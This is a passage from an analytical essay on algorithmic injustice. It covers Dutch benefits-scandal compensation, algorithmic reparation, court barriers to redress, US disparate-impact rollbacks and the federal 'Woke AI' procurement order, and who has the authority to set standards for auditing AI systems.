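Besides returning money, the government's aims include recognising the injustice and helping families to move past it, according to Officiële bekendmakingen's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), an official progress report. Every parent whom the government recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000. According to answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, about 60 percent received that minimum after a full assessment and 40 percent received more. The average was €40,400, which implies that those who received more than the minimum averaged about €56,000.

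Amnesty objected in 2021 that a fixed sum ignored individual circumstances and gave no redress for the discrimination itself. The full assessments have since addressed part of the first complaint. The second complaint has more to do with the standard. If a Dutch parent and a Moroccan parent lost the same amount and each received €30,000, the payment would treat their losses equally but give no redress for the discrimination that only the Moroccan parent suffered.

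Parents can also claim for further damage, such as ill health. They can submit a list of losses to a government website and expect an offer within about a month, or tell their story to SGH, a foundation that then works out a sum. SGH takes three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions, yet four in five parents choose it, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some may expect a higher offer, but the choice also suggests that many people who spent years being disbelieved want somebody to listen to them.

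SGH was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. A shortfall of 375 claims a month over the remaining 15 months would leave more than 5,000 families still waiting. By October the government expected to miss the target, and the responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the whole operation is heading towards €12 billion.

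Some of the compensation probably went to the wrong people. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated* (NL Times, 2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven insiders said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recipients were not victims. The government had classed these parents as victims because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefits without a warning letter. Records of such letters existed, but politicians had blocked their use. Government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said it could not establish how many parents were wrongly compensated without reassessing every file.

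At €30,000 each, 20,000 mistaken payments would come to at least €600 million. The ministry had a serious reason to take parents at their word, since demanding proof from them would have repeated part of the original wrong. But checking the state's own letters would have required nothing from parents and might have let officials reach the worst-affected families sooner.

The compensation also did not settle what the state owed the children. On 25 November 2026 The Hague District Court held the state liable for damage to one mother's children. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains the court's reasoning. The rules that the tax authority broke protect parents who apply for benefits, so a wrong to the mother did not automatically count as a wrong to her children. However, the authority had taken or withheld considerable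 sums over eight years and could have foreseen that the family would end up in serious need. It had breached a separate duty of care by giving too little weight to the children's interests.

The court has not yet set the damages and urged the two sides to settle. It also stressed that the case was exceptional, so other children cannot assume they will win. Families had expected a promised review of every child removal, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that it is not going ahead for now.

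By 2024 the Dutch state had paid thousands of individuals but had made little structural change to protect people like them from future systems. Amnesty had called for binding human rights assessments of public algorithms and a ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to look for suspects. In 2024 it concluded that the government had still not taken effective and binding measures against ethnic profiling, according to NL Times' *Dutch government not eliminating risks of ethnic profiling* (2024).

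### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic reparation* (2021), Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang argue that a system that treats groups alike can preserve disadvantages caused by past discrimination. They want reparative algorithms to identify these disadvantages, including ones that arise where racism and sexism combine, and work to undo them. They would use the same aim to decide whether an institution should have a system at all.

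Suppose a housing office has 100 flats to allocate each year, and groups A and B have equal need. For ten years its software gave 70 flats to A and 30 to B. Correcting the software means giving each group 50 from now on, but B has already missed 200 flats. A reparative version might give B 60 flats a year for the next twenty years to make up the difference.

Unlike a comparison of this year's shares, this proposal accounts for past injustice, but it can favour or disadvantage the wrong families. A family from A that applies next year may never have gained from the old software, and a family from B that missed out nine years ago may have moved away. If the office still has its records, it could give priority to the families it wronged, whatever their group. Group-wide reparation is easier to justify when the records are gone, or when the injustice damaged a whole neighbourhood and a list of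 applicants would miss most of the victims.

A preference for B could also break equal treatment law. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because employers had to consider each man's circumstances and could make exceptions. A fixed quota of 60 flats looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*, although the law on housing and ethnicity differs from the law on jobs and sex.

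American law is stricter in some ways. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was itself racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful.

These cases limit reparation without ruling it out. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer could replace cost with a measure of health without using race, and more Black patients would qualify. The legal risk is greater when a system gives people different scores or cutoffs because of their group, as Amsterdam came close to doing when it weighted its training data by nationality. An organisation that wants to use an algorithm to repair past harm would be wise to try changes that don't rely on group membership before it considers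 group preferences.

### Refusing and dismantling systems

Some critics think certain systems should not exist in any form. Their argument is strongest when the system's purpose is itself wrong. If a police force uses face recognition to follow members of a religious minority, fewer false matches would make the system more oppressive. A second argument is that people cannot properly control some systems. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using black box systems in high-risk areas such as benefit fraud, because neither officials nor claimants can challenge a decision that nobody can explain. It also wants to ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions with legal effects.

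Governments and companies sometimes end a system, as the Dutch state did with SyRI and Amsterdam did with Smart Check. Xiao and colleagues found that this was the rarest response, and warn that a discontinued feature can return in another form. Withdrawing a product may also be a way to avoid questions about it. Ending a system stops new wrongs of that kind, but people still have a claim for the old ones. If the tax authority had only switched off its risk model in 2019, the parents would have kept their debts.

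The main objection to dismantling a tool is that the process it replaced may be worse. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who had shown biases of their own. Suppose a tool wrongly suspends benefits for 40 of every 1,000 claimants, while caseworkers wrongly suspend them for 60. Dismantling the tool would harm 20 more people in every 1,000. Someone who cares mainly about the distribution of harm should keep the tool, at least if the worst-off groups also do better under it.

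A defender of dismantling can reply that claimants can question a caseworker and appeal to a supervisor, but cannot dispute a score that is kept secret. This depends on the caseworkers, though, and in the Dutch scandal, parents who asked officials what they had done wrong often got no answer. A comparison of caseworkers and programs should therefore cover explanations and appeals as well as errors, and include the option of changing the rules that both work under. If a missing signature led to a reminder, a wrongful flag from a person or a program would do far less damage.

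### Harms that courts do not recognise

If an organisation refuses to repair a failure, the people affected may have to go to court. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues) describes American courts as both the main route to redress for algorithmic harms and the main obstacle to it.

One difficulty is standing, the right to have a court hear the case. In federal courts, claimants must show an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and the court must be able to redress it. Under Supreme Court rulings on surveillance and inaccurate personal records, neither fear of a future harm nor a bare breach of procedure is enough. The Court used the same reasoning to deny standing to most of the people whom TransUnion had flagged as possible terrorists.

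Algorithmic harms often fit these conditions badly because many people each bear only some probability of harm. Suppose a biased hiring tool lowers the chance of an interview from 10 to 8 percent for each of 1,000 women. On average, 20 women lose an interview, but nobody can tell which 20. Each woman can prove only that her chances fell by two percentage points. Class actions help by letting courts treat the women together as what legal scholars have called a "statistical victim", but how to add up such probabilities is still an open question.

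Claimants also lack documents. A rejected applicant may not know that an employer used an algorithm, and the company that built it can protect the algorithm's workings as a trade secret. Companies can be liable for failing to act on dangers they know about, which gives them a reason not to look for them. European law gives claimants more help in getting information. Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola used the GDPR in Dutch courts to obtain data about their earnings, work assignments and suspensions.

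Even when documents are available, someone has to explain them. When deciding whether to admit expert evidence, American judges consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether the field generally accepts it. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the effects of algorithms, so a sound audit might not meet the last criterion.

In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators claimed that YouTube had restricted their videos because of race. They had little access to how its moderation worked, and the court found no evidence of intentional discrimination. Their free speech claim failed because they could not show that YouTube was a state actor. In hiring, US law does not always require proof of intent, because it also allows claims of disparate impact. Metcalf and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat proof of intent as a general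 barrier for people who lose opportunities to an algorithm.

These obstacles affect some standards more than others. A court can most easily help a named person who has suffered a definite loss because of a particular defendant. Structural injustice may have no single defendant, and even a judge who recognised it would have few ways to order a transfer of power. Someone with a strong structural complaint may therefore have to present it as an individual one and accept compensation instead of a change in who makes the decisions.

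Metcalf and colleagues suggest borrowing from environmental law, under which people affected by a project can challenge its impact assessment by arguing that it left out important effects, that its methods were inadequate, or that the agency should have chosen a less harmful design. If algorithms required similar assessments that the public could see and contest, claimants would not have to wait until they could prove a personal loss. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment does not go that far, since Article 27 gives affected people no right to see it. Procedural rights also don't guarantee a different outcome, because if a judge sends back a poor assessment, the agency may improve it and make the same decision.

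## Who has the authority to set the standard

An auditor can call an algorithm unjust even after a judge has dismissed the complaint against it, but then has to explain why anyone should accept the auditor's judgment over the judge's. Legislatures and courts have the most familiar claim to set the standard, but the people a system affects, expert auditors and the organisations that commission audits also have claims.

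### Legislatures and courts

Voters can remove legislators whose rules they dislike. Judges hear both sides, publish their reasons and can order a remedy. A legal standard applies to every organisation, so a company can't escape it by hiring a friendlier auditor. The main weakness of legal standards is that whoever holds power can change them even when the systems and their effects stay the same. Disparate impact, the doctrine behind many audits of hiring software, has been changing in this way in the United States since 2025.

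The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black people, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

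In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted guidelines on hiring tests that contain the four-fifths rule. Suppose a delivery company gives would-be drivers a reading test. Of 200 white applicants, 120 pass (60 percent), and of 100 Black applicants, 42 pass (42 percent). The ratio of the pass rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7, which is below four-fifths, so the test fails the rule.

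A test can fail the rule and still be lawful. In court, the applicants must first show that the test causes the gap. The company must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the company refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

### How the US government narrowed the standard

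On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC and the Justice Department had 45 days to review their cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Bars Disparate Impact Use From EEOC, DOJ Bias Cases* (2025). In 2024 the EEOC had supported a job applicant's lawsuit alleging that Workday's AI hiring software disproportionately screened people out by race, age and disability. Bloomberg Government expected the already scarce enforcement against AI tools to shrink further, because such cases rarely reveal intent.

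On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations with federal funding. It did not ask for public comment first, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The department still allows data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination. Under a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, private individuals cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so only the government could enforce those rules. Other departments have since dropped theirs, including Labor (HR Dive, 2026) and Education (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). This weakens the position of people harmed by systems like the hospital algorithm, which nobody appears to have designed to disadvantage Black patients.

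The most detailed argument came on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law. The office told the EEOC that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional, and that disparate impact should lead to liability only when the circumstances suggest intentional discrimination.

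The delivery company example shows how much this interpretation matters. Suppose the company's own study finds no link between reading scores and job performance. A road test would pick equally good drivers and narrow the gap, but would cost $40 more per applicant.

| Step | 1978 guidelines | 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reading test cause a gap? | Yes, the ratio is 0.7 | Yes, if applicants prove that the test itself is the cause |
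| Is the test job-related? | The company must show that it is, and its study suggests otherwise | Presumed, since drivers plausibly need to read |
| Is there an equally effective alternative? | The company has probably lost already | No, because the road test costs more |

The numbers are the same in both columns, but the company probably loses under the guidelines and wins under the opinion.

On 30 June the EEOC rescinded guidance that was nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the 1978 guidelines from federal hiring rules. In October the White House was reviewing the EEOC's plan to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that an official agenda projected a final rule for November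 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the rule yet.

Investigators are also losing a source of evidence. Since 1966 companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex and race of their workforce by job category. In July the EEOC proposed ending this requirement, calling the data "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It voted to do so on 8 December (Associated Press, 2026, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*). Investigators could not use these reports to prove that a hiring tool was biased, because the reports count employees rather than applicants, but they could use them to decide where to look.

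None of this repeals the 1991 statute. The June opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and state attorneys general can enforce federal statutes that prohibit disparate impact. The opinion does not address age discrimination, so it does not affect claims that hiring software screens out older applicants. States including California, Illinois and New Jersey have their own disparate-impact laws, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by a civil rights coalition. The administration is looking for ways to override such laws. Employers are unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds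 Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). A company that stops testing could still lose a lawsuit brought by a private plaintiff.

Both sides claim democratic authority. The administration is led by an elected president, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that in the 1960s the EEOC itself went beyond a statute that Congress had limited to intentional discrimination. But Congress has since added disparate impact to the statute. Until Congress or the Supreme Court decides otherwise, an auditor has good reason to give the statute more weight than an agency's current enforcement policy.

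### Language models the government buys

A second dispute concerns what AI systems may say about injustice. The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) covers language models that federal agencies buy. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that can distort a model's outputs, and lists "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" as part of DEI. The order therefore treats two of the standards that researchers use to audit AI as sources of error.

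Agencies may buy only models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a model should not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model can therefore explain intersectionality to a user who asks.

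The guidance that followed in December is milder. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and update purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, sellers must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the instructions a developer gives the model and the results of bias tests. If a seller refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

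Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance bans no particular model and mostly requires disclosure. But the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its contracts can influence what developers build for other customers. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the guidance to its own purchases.

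### Equal treatment and unequal effects

The administration's Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution guarantees individuals equal laws and has never guaranteed equal outcomes. In its view, nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer who is liable for such gaps will watch the race of the people it hires. The easiest way to avoid liability is then to choose by race, and somebody loses a job or a promotion as a result, as firefighters in New Haven did when the city threw out their exam. The administration concludes that a government that may not discriminate should not pressure employers to do so.

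The order on language models makes a parallel argument about truth. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had put representation ahead of accuracy.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replies that disparate-impact law has never punished gaps alone. Plaintiffs have to prove a substantial gap and then, if the employer shows the practice is necessary, find a less discriminatory alternative. Title VII itself rules out quotas. Removing a requirement that excludes people for no good reason makes the process fairer for everyone. A quota also makes no sense for many algorithms, such as one that values houses or predicts cancer. On the constitutional point, the coalition notes that the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing in 2015.

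The delivery company could respond to its ratio of 0.7 by passing six more Black applicants despite their failing scores. This would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8 but treat white applicants with the same scores worse. Or it could adopt the road test, which would apply the same rule to everyone. The administration's objection is strong against the first response and much weaker against the second, which the law encourages. The opinion relies mainly on court cases and incentives, and gives no figures for how often employers choose the first.

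The critics make compliance sound easier than it is. According to the opinion, a study to justify a hiring test requires between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. A small employer might well drop a useful test to avoid that work.

A more serious problem is that the Office of Legal Counsel presumes in its opinion that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, even though the Supreme Court struck down very similar requirements in *Griggs*. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair reading of the facts, but the Court said it was concerned with consequences, "not simply the motivation".

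In *Griggs*, the Court compared unfair tests to the fable of the stork and the fox, in which a host serves food in a dish that the guest cannot use. The Office of Legal Counsel stresses that the host knew the guest could not use the dish and intended that result. Machine learning often disadvantages people without anyone intending it. For example, a hiring model trained on past decisions can disadvantage a group that nobody was thinking about. If intent is the test, most of what auditors find in such systems will not count as a failure.

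### Whether an audit can be neutral

The December guidance suggests that developers test for bias with pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester could ask a model for a speech supporting stricter gun laws and another supporting looser ones, then compare the refusals, length and quality. This is a good test of even-handedness, and it works like the matched résumés in studies of hiring.

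Somebody still has to choose the pairs. A truth-seeking model should not give equal support to the claims that vaccines cause autism and that they do not, so the tester needs to know which disagreements are about facts. Suppose a federal health worker asks why the hospital algorithm selected too few Black patients. An accurate answer would mention that the algorithm predicted cost, and that unequal access to care may help explain why less was spent on Black patients. One auditor could call this answer truthful, while another could say that the developer had built the concept of systemic racism into the model.

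The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights quotes two technologists at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who object that the order "positions one ideological perspective as the default standard for neutrality". This seems right about the list of banned concepts, since calling systemic racism a distortion takes a position on whether it exists. But an order requiring models to attribute every racial gap to systemic racism would be no more neutral.

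The same is true of hiring. An auditor who tests only for equal treatment accepts the job's requirements as given, and one who measures impact has decided which groups and gaps matter. Auditors can apply a standard impartially, using the same method whoever benefits, and can report results against several standards, but they cannot be neutral about which standard defines failure. The administration's preference for equal treatment is a moral position that many people share, and it needs a defence as much as the alternatives do.

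### The people a system affects

Affected people have a claim to set the standard because they bear the consequences, and perhaps also because they know more. In the 1980s, feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory, according to which disadvantage can give people knowledge that others lack. People who depend on an institution have to learn how it works and where it fails, while those who run it can manage without understanding the people who depend on it. Patricia Hill Collins described Black domestic workers as "outsiders within", who saw the private lives of powerful white families without belonging to them. In careful versions of the theory, people have to develop this knowledge by comparing their experiences and working out what caused them.

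*Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes a survey of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare decisions. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. People on benefits were significantly less willing to accept the AI. Many British participants preferred human caseworkers even when the AI was equally fast and accurate, and being able to appeal to a human increased trust only slightly.

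The researchers also asked people to predict the other group's answers. People who were not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when offered a bonus for accuracy. Recipients understood the majority's view better than the majority understood theirs, as standpoint theory would predict.

This is a good reason not to use general opinion in place of recipients' opinions. Suppose 20 percent of the population receives benefits, and 30 percent of recipients and 60 percent of everyone else would accept an AI system. Overall support is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60 = 54 percent, so a city could report majority approval of a system that most recipients reject. The survey shows that outsiders misjudge recipients, but it measured preferences in imagined choices, so it doesn't establish that recipients judge AI correctly.

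The main objection is that members of a group disagree with each other. In the invented example, 30 percent of recipients would accept the AI, perhaps because they need the money sooner. Crenshaw's argument about Black women also applies, because the most prominent members of a group may not notice what happens to the others. Someone has to choose the group's representatives, and an organisation can choose people likely to agree with it. Even a sincere body such as Amsterdam's Participation Council could not speak for every recipient.

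When affected people disagree with one another, their claim to give a single verdict weakens much more than their claim to be heard. They are often the best source on what an audit should examine. A claimant, for example, may know that nobody can understand the office's letters long before the problem shows up in an error rate. An auditor can record their disagreements and ask who holds each view. Letting affected people decide alone is harder to justify, especially when the decision also burdens others.

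### Expert auditors

Experts can find things that affected people cannot see, such as the hospital algorithm's reliance on cost. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, auditors' credibility depends on their professionalism, access to data and independence. The paper expresses hope that audits will change technology as financial audits changed business in the twentieth century.

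Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that other bodies have written. Similarly, knowing how to measure an AI system does not give auditors special authority over what justice requires. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides understood the statistics and still disagreed about which errors mattered.

The same problem arose outside statistics in a civil rights audit of Facebook. Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace concluded in 2020 that the company's decision to leave up certain posts by Donald Trump represented "significant setbacks for civil rights". Someone who gives more weight to political speech could accept all their evidence but reject that conclusion.

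Experts have the authority to say when a standard can't be tested or met. For example, a system usually can't have both equal precision and equal error rates across groups. Experts can also report that the labels are too unreliable to support any verdict. If legislators ignore this advice, they may write rules that nobody can follow.

### Organisations that commission audits

An organisation that orders an audit usually knows the system best, pays for the work and has to act on the findings. It may also want to do better than the law requires. For example, a hospital could ask for equal access to care regardless of income, even if no statute protects poor patients. When an audit is voluntary, nobody else can impose a standard.

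However, the organisation also benefits from passing, so it may settle for audit-washing, a poor audit that makes a poor system look credible. The German Marshall Fund says this is common when a company audits itself without clear standards, and warns that it can distract from the harm. An organisation can do this without inventing data. For example, the benefits tool that satisfied equalised odds but failed two other metrics would pass an audit if the office chose equalised odds after seeing the results.

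Privacy assessments in the United States show what can happen when companies set the goals. The Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated privacy to get an outside assessment, but the assessor checks them against the companies' own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times during the period it covered.

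Honest auditors do not fully solve the problem. Facebook commissioned its civil rights audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and campaigners, and the final 89-page report criticized the company severely. But Facebook had not committed in advance to following the recommendations. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it would not make "every change they call for". Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". The audit also covered only the United States, although Facebook faced scrutiny over human rights in other countries.

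An organisation that commissions an audit can reasonably choose a standard above the legal minimum, provided it publishes the standard before testing and lets the auditor report the results. It should not decide what the minimum is, because it has the most to lose from a failure.

### Public reason and the theorists of oppression

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how people who disagree deeply about religion and morality can live under the same laws. He answered that, on basic questions of justice, officials should justify their use of power with reasons that free and equal citizens could reasonably accept, a practice he called public reason. A minister may think that fraud is a sin, but should defend a fraud-detection tool by showing, for instance, that it protects money meant for people in need. Rawls did not require everyone to agree with the result. Public reason often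 allows several answers, and citizens can then choose among them by voting.

Rawls's idea of public reason supports different rules for different auditors. A standard that the state enforces should rest on reasons that people with opposing views could accept. Churches, universities and campaign groups belong to what Rawls called the background culture, where people may argue from any theory they like. Amnesty International could therefore judge an AI system by a theory of justice that not everyone accepts, while a regulator would need a more widely acceptable reason to fine the system's owner.

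Equal treatment passes the test of public reason because almost anyone can see why race should not decide who gets a job. The rule against unnecessary barriers also passes, since even people who distrust talk of systemic racism can object to a pointless diploma requirement. Public reason therefore does not settle the dispute between the administration and its critics over hiring. It does count against official standards that declare one side's account of society a distortion or require everyone to accept it.

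Theorists of oppression reply that judgments about what is "reasonable" are not neutral. Iris Marion Young argued that the ideal of impartiality can make the dominant group's view look universal and everyone else's look like special pleading. Before American women popularised the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, many people treated unwanted advances at work as a private matter. Women who complained were reporting a serious injustice that did not fit the concepts others recognised. An auditor in 1970 who could use only widely accepted reasons might have missed it too.

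A follower of Rawls can answer that public reason permits new arguments. In his later work, Rawls let citizens argue from their own religious or moral doctrines as long as they eventually gave public reasons too, and the case against harassment now rests on public reasons. This is a good answer about what people may say, but it is less helpful about who gets heard while a new idea still sounds unreasonable.

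Young proposed giving oppressed groups public support to organise, a guaranteed voice and a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as land use on Native American reservations. For a welfare algorithm, the veto might belong to an elected council of recipients. The veto would protect recipients from a majority that misjudges their views, as the survey suggests the majority does. But the council could also block a tool that would help many recipients, and those who wanted the tool would need a way to overrule the council.
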